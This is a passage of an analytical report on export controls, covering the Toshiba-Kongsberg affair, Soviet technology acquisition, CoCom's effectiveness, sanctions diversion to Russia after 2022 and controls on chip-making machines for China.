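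American and Norwegian experts seem to have agreed that the Soviet Union already knew how to design quiet propellers and could finish them by hand, as American yards still largely did. But hand finishing took a lot of time and labour, and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines. The Norwegian government therefore thought the machines mattered mainly because they let the Soviet Union fit quiet propellers to its fleet much sooner. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, similarly said the Soviet Union had achieved most of its advances in submarines itself, but that spying and Western technology had helped in acoustics and production methods.

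This is the most convincing account of the damage, and it resembles the case of the ball-bearing grinders. But the yard already had some of this capacity. Toshiba employees who visited it said they saw a French machine cutting a "very twisted propeller" of a kind suited to quiet submarines. By 1987 American officials had also come to believe that the yard used Toshiba's five-axis machines for submarines and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers. If they were right, the Norwegian controllers helped Soviet submarines less than Congress supposed, and the machines that helped most were closer to the French ones. The public evidence does not show how many submarine propellers the yard cut on any of these machines.

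### Discovery and penalties

Kumagai, Wako Koeki's former representative in Moscow, exposed the affair in a letter to CoCom in December 1985. He had reportedly asked for money to keep quiet after losing his job, and he wrote the letter when he didn't get it. Pentagon officials claimed instead that they had pieced the case together from clues.

Neither Japan nor Norway acted for more than a year. The United States raised the matter with Japan in early to mid-1986 and again that December. Japan denied the allegations both times, relying the second time on information from Toshiba. Meanwhile, Toshiba Machine employees were burning documents in the factory's furnaces. Norwegian officials were also sceptical when they heard the allegations in early 1987. Their defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, explained that earlier American accusations against Norwegian firms had turned out to be unfounded.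 Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine only after the story had reached the American press in March 1987.

By then Japan's three-year limit for prosecuting the sale itself had expired. In 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives of supplying parts and software after the sale. It fined the company about $15,700, roughly 0.06% of the value of the two sales, and suspended both men's prison sentences. In Norway a two-year limit ruled out most charges, but prosecutors could still charge Green with giving false information.

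The administrative penalties hurt more. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, a penalty King's College London values at more than $100 million. The chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and replaced the parent company's chief executive.

Nobody could take the machines back, but both governments could cut off support for them. Toshiba's contract included five years of service and spare parts. The Japanese ban covered both, and Kongsberg ended its hardware and software support. It is unclear how much the shipyard still depended on that support after three years of using the machines. The United States and Japan also began joint research on detecting submarines, to recover some of what they thought they had lost.

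### The argument over sanctions

Many members of Congress thought Japan and Norway had reacted too weakly, and wanted to make an example of the firms. The Senate voted 92 to 5 for an amendment that would ban most Toshiba imports. Trade friction with Japan made the proposal more popular. Pentagon officials, who were fighting an attempt in Congress to relax American controls on re-exports, argued that the affair showed the allies could not be trusted to control such goods themselves.

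The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. The Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) argue that allies would be less willing to strengthen their controls, and might retaliate, if Congress punished their companies. A government would also have less reason to help uncover violations if doing so was likely to bring foreign sanctions on its own firms. The State Department wanted to keep severe penalties available but let the president decide when to use them.

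Norway's behaviour partly supports Congress's position. Wicken writes that Norwegian police went through 10,000 pages of Kongsberg's records partly to convince Washington that sanctions were unnecessary, and the search exposed sales that nobody had initially been looking for. But when Norway then asked the other countries involved for help, only West Germany cooperated. As the State Department had feared, governments that had just seen what happened to Toshiba may have preferred not to find anything.

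In August 1987 the CIA reported new evidence that Toshiba Corporation itself had been passing microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The CIA officer calls this evidence strong but not conclusive. Japan denied the charge, and an official told the officer that General Colin Powell had left a briefing unconvinced. The agency gave Congress the same briefing it gave the White House, so members could use it against the administration's case. Congress passed a trade bill with sanctions in August 1988.

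Japan had tightened its law eleven months earlier. It raised the maximum prison sentence for violations from three years to five, which also extended the time limit for prosecution, and allowed export bans of up to three years. MITI increased its licensing staff from 40 to 62 and planned to have 103. Norway proposed a ten-year time limit for prosecution and penalties for everyone who took part in a violation. The sanctions cannot have caused these changes, but the threat of them probably contributed a good deal.

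The affair also reduced Japan's legal sales to the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported that exports to the country were down by about 20% by March 1988, and that Japan had sold it hardly any machinery in the second half of 1987. Takashi Murakami of Japan's association for trade with the Soviet bloc said that companies were worried about the American reaction, not about Soviet submarines. The United States accounted for about 38% of Japan's trade and the Soviet Union for 1.3%. Japanese businessmen and officials complained that European violations had received far less attention. American officials were waiting to see whether the new caution would last.

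## Leakage through neutral countries and what the Soviet Union gained

Toshiba Machine shipped its milling machines directly to Leningrad on false papers. According to Galeev and Sastry, this was unusually brazen, because smugglers normally sent goods through a third country first. Countries outside CoCom suited them well because a dealer in a neutral country could openly buy an American computer and resell it to the Soviet bloc, sometimes without breaking any law.

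In the summer of 1986, specialised computers and related equipment worth about $11 million went through Austria to East Germany in two shipments. American officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) thought the computers had probably ended up in the Soviet Union, but said nobody had broken the law.

### The VAX computers

Richard Mueller, a West German businessman, supplied the Soviet bloc from the early 1970s and at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries. The Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) calls people like him contract diverters. Mueller agreed on orders with Soviet trade officials in Moscow, some of whom were intelligence officers. In such deals, the diverter arranged the purchase and shipping, and the Soviet side usually paid by letter of credit.

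The American government put Mueller on a list of forbidden customers in 1981. He then bought two VAX computers, made by the Digital Equipment Corporation of Massachusetts, through a firm called Deutsche Integrated Time. Time magazine reported that the seller was Digital's West German subsidiary. West Germany belonged to CoCom, so Mueller made this purchase without going through a neutral country.

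In 1983 Mueller tried to deliver seven large VAX computers, which engineers could use to design microchips. His dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany bought them in the United States. A Swedish container ship, the Elgaren, carried some of the equipment to Hamburg, where it was due to stop for seven hours. American officials warned the West Germans only a day before it arrived. Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* reports that a judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, but three appeal judges overruled him while the ship was still in port. West German customs officers seized the equipment on 9 November. Donald Regan, the American treasury secretary, thanked the West German government a month later in his *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan* (1983).

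Sweden stopped another shipment at Helsingborg on 21 November, an hour before it was due to leave. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) described it as a complete missile guidance system. The shipment was probably part of the same order. If so, the description was exaggerated, because the Defense Department later judged the machines useful mainly for chip design.

The Pentagon eventually got the computers from Hamburg and traded them to the Air Force for an old IBM machine, which it used to track export licences. According to Tech Monitor, a sign in the new computer centre dedicated it to the KGB, "which funded this project".

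Mueller lost most of one large order in the seizures. The Defense Department estimated that he had delivered equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars since 1978.

### A bargain with neutral governments

To prevent leakage, the Bucy task force proposed in 1976 that the United States sell neutral countries only the technology it would be willing to sell directly to communist ones. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, point out that this would have severely restricted American exports.

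Congress instead amended the Export Administration Act in 1985 so that a country outside CoCom could receive the same easier licensing as a member if it agreed to export restrictions comparable in practice to CoCom's. A Swedish or Austrian manufacturer that needed American parts every month probably gained more from quick licences than the country lost by stopping a few dealers from reselling computers. In the supplier game described earlier, rewarding a country for refusing to sell has the same effect as penalising it for selling, and it offends that country's government less. A neutral state could also tighten its own law without joining an alliance against Moscow. The Insider lists Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland as non-members that cooperated with CoCom.

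The bargain had little effect at first. The Austrian shipments took place a year after the amendment. A few years after the VAX affair, the Swedish magazine Svensk Tidskrift judged that the traffic was continuing much as before, although in less favourable conditions.

Better laws in neutral countries could close only some of the routes. The Defense Department had identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that diverted goods, and it thought there were many more. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Soviet agents obtained most of their Western material through Western Europe and Japan, where most governments belonged to CoCom. According to a 1982 Congressional Research Service collection, East European intelligence services also set up dummy firms in Western Europe and approached American companies through the companies' affiliates there.

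### The Farewell documents

Western governments learned how the Soviet Union organised its acquisition of Western technology from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in Directorate T, the KGB branch responsible for this work. He passed its internal papers to French intelligence in 1981–82 under the code name Farewell. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* confirms that the Defense Department's 1985 paper made much of this material public.

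According to the papers, a weapons designer who wanted, say, the manuals for an IBM computer sent a request through his ministry to the Military Industrial Commission, which supervised all Soviet weapons development. The commission set a priority and a maximum price and gave the job to one or more collectors. The collectors included the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), East European services, the foreign trade ministry and scientific bodies. The commission reserved about half a billion roubles a year for such purchases.

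Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests. They brought back over 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents, and Soviet military projects used about half the equipment and a fifth of the documents. One item was an American machine for testing memory chips. Soviet engineers copied its design, which the Defense Department says saved them several hundred man-years of work.

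About 90% of the documents that Soviet collectors obtained were unclassified, and some of the collectors' methods were legal. *The Farewell Dossier* (2008) describes how leaders of the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and chip company to the tour, which left the Pentagon too little time to object.

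A separate programme bought production equipment in bulk, often through diverters such as Mueller. In about ten years it acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, some of which were not under export control. By the Bucy task force's reasoning, this equipment mattered more than finished computers.

The papers are good evidence of what the Soviet Union acquired but weaker evidence of what it gained, because Soviet ministries had to justify their requests and the KGB its budget. The ministries claimed to have saved 1.4 billion roubles in research costs in 1976–80. That is less than the roughly 2.5 billion the commission reserved over the same period, though much of that may have gone unspent. The Defense Department acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings but still thought the total was conservative.

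It is also hard to tell from the papers how well the controls worked. Each year collectors met about a third of the requests at least in part, and the Defense Department took the unmet requests as a sign that controls and security had some effect. But designers may have asked for more than they expected to get, and nobody knows what share of their requests would have been met under free trade.

The National Academies report that about 70% of the acquired items were subject to Western export controls, and that this share hardly changed when controls became stricter in the early 1980s. Adding goods to the control list raises the controlled share of whatever the collectors acquire, so the share could have stayed at 70% even if smuggling had become harder. The steady share therefore isn't enough to show that the stricter rules achieved little.

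### Measuring the technology gap

The Defense Department estimated that the overall Western lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, largely because of the equipment the Soviet Union had acquired. If that is right, Soviet industry made advances in about ten years that had taken the West about sixteen.

The department gave these figures without showing how it derived them. An analyst would usually estimate such a lead by comparing the dates when a Western product and its Soviet equivalent appeared, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as an equivalent. Suppose a Western chip went on sale in 1974, a Soviet laboratory had a working copy in 1979, and a Soviet factory could make it reliably in 1983. The lead is five years if the laboratory copy counts as an equivalent and nine if only reliable factory production does.

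Other American estimates from the period vary about as much. Maurice Mountain of the Pentagon gave a much smaller figure in 1978. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) made separate comparisons for different kinds of computer equipment. A 1986 CIA report, which Merton describes in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, covered the semiconductor industry as a whole.

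| Estimate | Technology | Lead over the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| Defense Department, for the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
| Defense Department, for 1985 | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |
| CIA, March 1985 | Computer memory devices | At least 3 years |
| CIA, March 1985 | High-performance magnetic storage | More than 10 years |
| CIA, 1986 | Semiconductors | 8–9 years |

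If Mountain and the 1985 paper measured roughly the same thing, the gap did not narrow between 1978 and 1985. The CIA's figure for 1986 suggests that it narrowed much less than the Pentagon claimed. The CIA did agree that imported Western technology had reduced the Soviet lag.

The Pentagon had an interest in showing a dramatic change. In its paper, it called for stricter controls and wrote that the West was "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup". A lead that had halved in a decade strengthened the case for both stricter controls and more defence spending. The estimate may still be correct, but the starting figure of 10–12 years should be treated with particular caution, because a high starting figure makes the Soviet gain look larger.

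### Why acquiring a machine was not enough

Soviet factory managers were under pressure to meet output targets. Stopping a production line to install new equipment risked missing the target, and managers had no competitors forcing them to modernize. The economist Philip Hanson saw the consequences in the chemical industry, where imports of Western plant led to continuing dependence on foreign suppliers. Soviet managers were reluctant even to run the plants on their own judgment. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts from Hanson's study that one group made British exporters change the instruction "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise".

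Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but years later, according to Merton, a 1975 survey found many of them unused, while 85% of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. When organisations did want a machine, they often competed for it. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, arms plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee had all pursued the same IBM computer.

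The Soviet Union copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that it kept part of the American model number, but copying alone could not close the gap with the West. If it takes two years to obtain a new Western chip and another five to learn how to mass-produce it, a factory will always be seven years behind, however many chips its spies steal. The Defense Department expected the gap to widen again, because copying a newer chip meant tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering the complicated process that produced them.

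Smuggled equipment also came without reliable service. The Soviet Union illegally obtained a $70,000 American image processor through Britain, then sent it back to the manufacturer for an upgrade. American agents seized it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet computer device siezed on return to US*.

The Soviet armed forces had first claim on money, equipment and the best engineers, so they absorbed technology better than civilian industry did. For example, Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved five years in developing a radar for their own aircraft. But military advances seldom spread to civilian factories, and civilian industry produced little that the military could use. In the West, consumer markets drove much of the progress in electronics, which arms makers could use.

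### Did CoCom work?

Hanson thought the embargo "probably" constrained Soviet military development by helping to delay it. Galeev and Sastry go further, writing that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", although they later allow that its results may have been mixed. They rightly emphasise that the Soviet Union never developed computer companies that could compete abroad. But they also describe how badly Soviet agencies allocated the computers they obtained, and that misallocation would have held the industry back under free trade too.

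Levin and colleagues instead attribute the gap mainly to the Soviet economy. They point out that the gap did not close after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969. In its 1986 report, the CIA likewise put most of the blame on poor Soviet production and management and called export controls only "possibly" a factor.

The early history of computing also suggests that a country could fall far behind without an embargo. Goodman notes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that Britain, West Germany, France, Sweden and the Soviet Union had all built electronic computers by the early 1950s, and that the American lead was overwhelming by the mid-1960s. Western Europe lagged too, despite much freer access to American technology. But a West European company could buy an American computer when it needed one, while CoCom made this much harder for a Soviet weapons laboratory.

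These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different things. Soviet planning probably explains most of the gap between the two economies. Hanson's claim is about military capabilities, where the Soviet Union used foreign technology best and delay was therefore most likely to matter. The best indirect evidence for that delay is the effort the Soviet Union put into avoiding it. Merton cites its lobbying against the controls, and the half a billion roubles a year for special purchases is further evidence of that effort, though neither shows how long the delay was.

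In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue that control lists grow because almost any advanced technology has some military use, because presidents use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and because politicians attack one another for leniency. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. A longer list is harder to enforce and gives allies more reasons to defect. The United States then tries to coerce the allies' firms, as it did over the Soviet gas pipeline, while the target finds ways round the controls. They conclude that the Soviet Union's own economic system hurt it more than CoCom did, and they expect controls on China to work less well because China absorbs technology much better.

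Lind and Mastanduno use the Pentagon's estimate that acquired technology cut the Western lead by about six years, but they also argue that the Soviet Union could not make good use of what it acquired. These claims are in tension. If the estimate is right, Western equipment helped Soviet microelectronics a great deal, and the equipment that controls kept out might have helped it further. Otherwise, the leaks did less damage than Lind and Mastanduno suggest.

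Poor absorption can also make controls more effective. A country that can't learn to improve on an imported machine has to keep buying newer models. Hanson's chemical plants fit this pattern, and the Defense Department thought Soviet weapons makers depended on the West in the same way for new ideas. Each new purchase gave the West another chance to refuse or delay, so the weakness of the Soviet economy may have added to CoCom's effect. This is probably the best reply to Lind and Mastanduno on the Soviet case, but it gives little reason to expect controls to work against a buyer that learns quickly and so needs to buy a machine only once.

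On the Texas National Security Review podcast *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, Mastanduno said that controls were worth the effort if governments kept the list short and expected only a modest contribution to their lead. Lind added that delaying a rival was useful only if the leading country invested in its own innovation in the meantime.

Whether governments can keep a control list short is less settled than Lind and Mastanduno's article suggests. CoCom's European members won deep cuts to the embargo list in the 1950s, and Lind and Mastanduno think the embargo worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the list was narrow. They still oppose creating a new CoCom, partly because they expect the United States would use it for wider political aims. The old committee at least gave allies a regular place to resist such aims.

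## Russia since 2022: how much trade moved to third countries

Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, so governments that wanted to cut off its arms industry after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had to act outside the arrangement. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan led a coalition with Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. Switzerland, which had stayed out of CoCom, also joined. China, India, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) did not.

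The EU had most of its first restrictions in place by mid-March 2022. They covered dual-use technology, industrial machinery and luxury goods. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) counts 21 packages of sanctions by August 2026. American controls also applied to goods made abroad, under the foreign direct product rule.

Ukrainian investigators kept finding Western parts in Russian weapons. *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production*, from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, describes a study of almost 2,800 foreign components from destroyed or captured equipment. The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on a common high priority list of 50 types of goods that matter most to Russian arms makers. Microchips are in the top tier because guided weapons need them and Russia hardly makes any. The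 other tiers include radio and satellite navigation parts, bearings, optical components, equipment for making and testing electronics, and computer-controlled machine tools.

### How customs records reveal diversion

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so researchers work out its imports from what other countries report selling to it. To find diverted goods, they look for unusual exports to Russia's neighbours. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) does this for EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. These countries are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can move from them to Russia with few checks.

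To test whether exports to Armenia rose just because Armenians were buying more, Chupilkin and colleagues compared exports of sanctioned and other goods, to these three countries and to the rest of the world, before and after the sanctions. If Armenians had become richer, they would also have bought more unsanctioned goods. Exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by roughly 20–45% more than exports of other goods, although the two had moved together before March 2022.

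Many of these goods never reached their declared destinations. A lorry from Germany to Kyrgyzstan can drive through Russia, and its cargo should appear in the statistics twice, as a German export and a Kyrgyz import. For one group of engine parts, recorded imports were worth 95% of recorded exports in 2021 but 17% in 2022. The parts that account for the drop probably stayed in Russia. About half of the extra exports to the three countries went missing from the import records in this way.

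To see how much of the lost trade these routes replaced, Chupilkin and colleagues divided the rise in exports to the three countries by the fall in direct exports to Russia. For cars with large engines, exports to the three countries rose by $274 million and exports to Russia fell by $606 million, a ratio of 45%. The ratio was above 50% for more than 450 products but below 10% for sanctioned goods as a whole. The calculation assumes that all the extra goods went on to Russia. The trade mattered more to the intermediaries, since the additional Western exports in 2022 were equivalent to 8–11% of the Armenian and Kyrgyz economies.

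The new routes took only two to four months to set up. In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia. After that, fewer dual-use goods went missing relative to other goods, but some still did.

### How far imports fell

Studies of Russia's imports of the listed goods have reached quite different results. KSE Institute (2024) put them at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. Bruegel's *Use the financial system to enforce export controls on Russia* put them at $12.5 billion for the whole year, roughly the pre-invasion level.

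Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) reported results more favourable to the controls in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the first issue of a new quarterly series. They found that imports fell to well under half their earlier level after the invasion. Chinese sales brought a recovery by late 2022, but total imports did not return to the pre-war level. The estimate relied on exports reported by Russia's trading partners, and the researchers warned that it was too low because sellers had reason to hide their trade with Russia.

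KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) compares official statistics with records of individual import transactions and finds a large undercount. Hong Kong's recorded exports of listed goods to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, but the paper estimates that the real trade may have doubled. Chinese statistics seem to have missed another $6–7 billion of goods, nearly all of them microchips. With the missing trade included, Russia's imports in 2023 may have matched or exceeded the pre-war level before falling in 2024.

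The 2023 result is fairly convincing because two kinds of data agree and KSE had to revise its earlier account to reach it. The fall in 2024 is less certain. Risinger and colleagues noted that the transaction records available outside Russia became incomplete after 2023, so part of the fall may be due to missing records.

### Western goods and Chinese substitutes

The seller's country does not show whose product Russia bought. According to bne IntelliNews, KSE researchers estimated that almost half the imports they examined from the first ten months of 2023 were goods made for companies based in coalition countries. If a Hong Kong dealer sells Russia a German company's chip, enforcement has failed. If a Chinese company sells its own chip, the coalition can stop the sale only by pressuring China or by controlling something the manufacturer needs.

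China seems to have replaced most of the static converters, which change electric current from one form to another, that the coalition used to supply to Russia. The second *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock 2026) reports that China and the coalition each supplied about half of Russia's imports of these converters in 2021, and that China supplied 95% by 2025. But China's share can also rise during a shortage. Its share of certain radar, transmitter and display parts rose from 39% to 81% while the value of its sales fell by more than half, so Russia's total recorded imports of these parts must have dropped by over three quarters.

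Hong Kong mostly handles other countries' chips. According to a report by the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, a campaign group, summarised by The Insider, a trader called Woeroon sent Russia more than 25,000 parcels of restricted European goods, worth about $28 million, in two years. Over half the shipments were integrated circuits. Woeroon replaced the same owner's previous company, which was sanctioned in October 2024. The report's co-author thinks manufacturers are usually careless rather than complicit, because the same chips go into household appliances and dealers freely resell the surplus.

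Turkey has supplied its own goods as well as other countries'. The French research institute CEPII (2025) found that Russia's imports of sanctioned products from Turkey more than tripled after the invasion, and those from Armenia rose elevenfold from a small base. 24 Kanal's *Шпарини на мільйони* describes a German case in which employees of a Russian company allegedly ordered microcontrollers, sensors and bearings in the name of a German firm and had them sent through Turkey. The UAE's share is harder to measure because the country does not publish trade data by product. An earlier KSE investigation put it at about 5% of Russia's imports of listed goods in 2023.

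### Machine tools

Computer-controlled machine tools are the clearest case of backfill. Russia used to buy the vast majority of them from coalition countries, which include the world's leading makers. Chinese manufacturers took over the market in 2022–23, when Russian arms factories were expanding. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that machine tools are the only tier of the list whose imports have grown in the official figures since the controls began.

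By 2025 Russia was paying China about four times as much for these goods as China's other customers were. It had few other sellers and bought too little to bargain. Some of the difference may be because Russia bought larger or more advanced machines. If most of it is a mark-up, Russia could be spending more than before and still getting fewer machines.

Some European machines may still reach Russia through Central Asia. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, told 24 Kanal that EU exports of machine tools had risen by 700% to Uzbekistan and almost 480% to Kazakhstan since the invasion. But he cited only about €1.4 million of re-exports from Uzbekistan, and both countries may have been buying the tools for their own factories.

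### How much more Russia paid

Researchers usually measure prices by dividing the value of a shipment by its quantity. In an example from BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% from 2021 to 2024 while the quantity fell by 13% (Fortune, 2025), so the average price roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02). The table compares this example with BOFIT's overall result for Chinese goods, reported in The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), and with figures from other studies.

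| Source | Goods and comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Chinese dual-use and industrial goods sold to Russia, compared with other goods, 2022–23 | 10–15% extra rise |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Exports to Russia from Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, 2022–23 | About 70% rise |
| Fortune | Sanctioned Turkish goods sold to Russia, compared with other exports | 25–55% rise |
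| The Moscow Times | Controlled Chinese goods, 2021–24 | 87% rise, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Listed Chinese goods, compared with the price China's other customers paid, 2025 | About 300% premium |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Listed goods from all suppliers, compared with the world price | Under 50% premium for most of the war |

Part of the spread comes from timing, because Chinese sellers raised their prices as Russia came to depend on them. The 300% figure also compares what Russia paid with what other customers paid. Russia was already paying China more than others did in 2021, so the figure overstates the increase. Average prices can also rise without any mark-up. If a Russian factory replaces a German bearing with the best Chinese one, the average price Russia pays for Chinese bearings rises even if the factory pays the same as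 other buyers.

The premium across all suppliers is the most useful figure for estimating the total cost to Russia. If Russia paid 50% more than it otherwise would have for the $12.5 billion of listed goods that Bruegel counted for 2023, the surcharge was about $4.2 billion, which is probably near the upper end of the range.

### Pressure on banks and traders

In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Such penalties on outsiders who deal with the target are called secondary sanctions. They work like the penalty for selling in the supplier game, except that they fall on the seller's bank, which risks losing access to the American financial system over one customer's business. There was already some evidence that banks could stop diversion. Chupilkin and colleagues found much less rerouting of goods that traders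 usually buy with letters of credit, which require banks to check both parties.

India reacted most visibly. In 2023 it sold Russia about $1–10 million a month of goods in the tier that includes discrete electronic components and navigation equipment. Monthly sales reached $69 million in June 2024. In July a senior American Treasury official reportedly warned the Indian Banks' Association about such trade. Sales still rose to $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Orders already on their way could explain the delay, though Risinger and colleagues think efforts to balance trade between the two countries also played some part.

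China had much more business at stake, and its banks seem to have changed how they took part in the trade rather than withdrawing from it. The premium Russia paid for Chinese goods did not jump after the American order. By August 2026 the yuan and other Asian currencies accounted for 22.8% of payments for Russian exports to Asia, down from 42% a year earlier. The rouble replaced these currencies, and trade grew. Kommersant's *Экспорт перетекает на Восток* (2026) attributes the fall in their share mainly to Chinese banks' fear of secondary sanctions.

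The EU has also begun to penalise whole countries. After it restricted exports to Kyrgyzstan in its twentieth sanctions package, the Kyrgyz government decided to shut down 50 companies involved in risky transactions, according to Vlasiuk. It is too early to tell whether the trade has moved to other companies. A report described by bne IntelliNews found that flows of some listed goods to Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased in 2025.

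Trade between China and Russia shrank in 2025, but BOFIT (2026) reports that it grew by over 20% in the first half of 2026. A later Kommersant article reports that Russian imports from China rose by about a third from January to September, and that machinery and equipment accounted for most of the growth in Russia's imports from all countries. These totals include many civilian goods. They are also becoming less reliable, because partner countries' statistics now cover about 70% of Russian imports, compared with more than 80% before 2022.

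### Cost, delay and weapons output

The controls delayed Russia's purchases by months, and stockpiling reduced the effect of that delay. In December 2021, Russia bought $63 million of top-tier chips from the Netherlands, compared with about $20 million in a usual month. The extra chips would have lasted about two months at the normal rate.

None of these trade studies measures how many weapons Russia would have built without the controls. In *China's Support for Russia*, Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026) write that the Russian arms industry has proved more resilient than most analysts expected in 2022. They cite Chinese machine tools, electronics and drone parts as a key reason. By contrast, *From sanctions to price surges*, the BOFIT study, concludes from the higher prices that sanctions have effectively limited Russia's access to the goods.

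BOFIT's data on bearings show why that conclusion may be too strong. China sold Russia fewer bearings, but Risinger and colleagues found that Russia had turned to Malaysia, Thailand and Kazakhstan for the tier of goods that includes them, and that its total imports in this tier had probably fallen little. A better argument for the controls is that Russia's arms industry was growing quickly and needed more parts than before the war. Imports at the 2021 level could still have held production back, especially since higher prices meant that the same money bought fewer goods. Shortages of some components probably did limit production, but the industry still expanded.

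Russia now depends heavily on China, which charges it more than other customers and could cut it off. Deryugina and Shepotylo want the EU to use its trade with China as leverage, offering better access to European markets if China verifiably stops its military-relevant support for Russia and threatening penalties if it does not. Congress made a similar offer to neutral countries in 1985, but they stood to lose only a few dealers' resale business, and China would be giving up much more.

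## Chip-making machines: American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers

China has replaced Western suppliers in much of Russia's machine-tool market, but it still imports most of the machines it uses to make chips. Five companies account for 80–85% of the world market in these machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron (TEL) of Japan. Together, the three governments could therefore withhold nearly everything a modern chip factory needs, but so far they have agreed to withhold only the most advanced machines.

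### Who makes which machine

A chip consists of many patterned layers built on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition machine first covers the wafer with a thin film. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. An etching machine then removes the film wherever the pattern leaves it uncovered. Inspection machines look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below.

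The table draws on the company profiles in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP that uses sales data from all five companies.

| Machine | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (about 83% of the market), Nikon, Canon |
| Coating and developing | TEL |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam, TEL |
| Etching | Lam, TEL, Applied Materials |
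| Inspection | KLA, Applied Materials, TEL |

If Lam refuses to sell a Chinese factory an etching machine, the factory can try TEL, so a control on etching machines requires at least the American and Japanese governments to cooperate. Chinese companies make some etching machines too. But only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, so the Dutch government can keep them out of China without worrying that a competitor will take the order. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss, and has told investors that it could not stay in business without them.

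Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), compared with 13.5 nm for EUV, as Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* The best DUV machines use immersion lithography, which puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. They can print the patterns for a 28 nm chip in one exposure. (Chip sizes such as 28 nm are rough labels for how advanced a chip is, and smaller is better.) To reach 7 nm, a factory has to expose the same layer several times, and each extra exposure adds a chance of error.

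A chipmaker without EUV can still make advanced chips by exposing each very fine layer several times with DUV machines, if it has enough of them and can bear the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has 20 such layers and each exposure ruins 1% of the chips. Going from one exposure per layer to four cuts the share of chips that survive from 82% to 45%, and the lithography machine takes four times as long over each of those layers.

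### The refusals from 2019 to 2024

In 2019 ASML was about to send its first EUV machine to China when the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked the sale, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The machine contained too few American parts for Washington to block the sale directly. amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece that opposes further legislation, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo went to the Dutch prime minister instead, and that the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. In terms of the supplier game, the Americans were trying to raise the Dutch estimate of the security loss. The export licence lapsed, and no EUV machine has gone to China since.

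In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, imposed controls on exports of chip-making machines to all of China. These covered machines used only for advanced chips, which for processors meant 16/14 nm and below. The United States also barred Americans from supporting Chinese factories that made such chips, including by servicing machines already installed there. American companies gave up this business before their foreign competitors had to.

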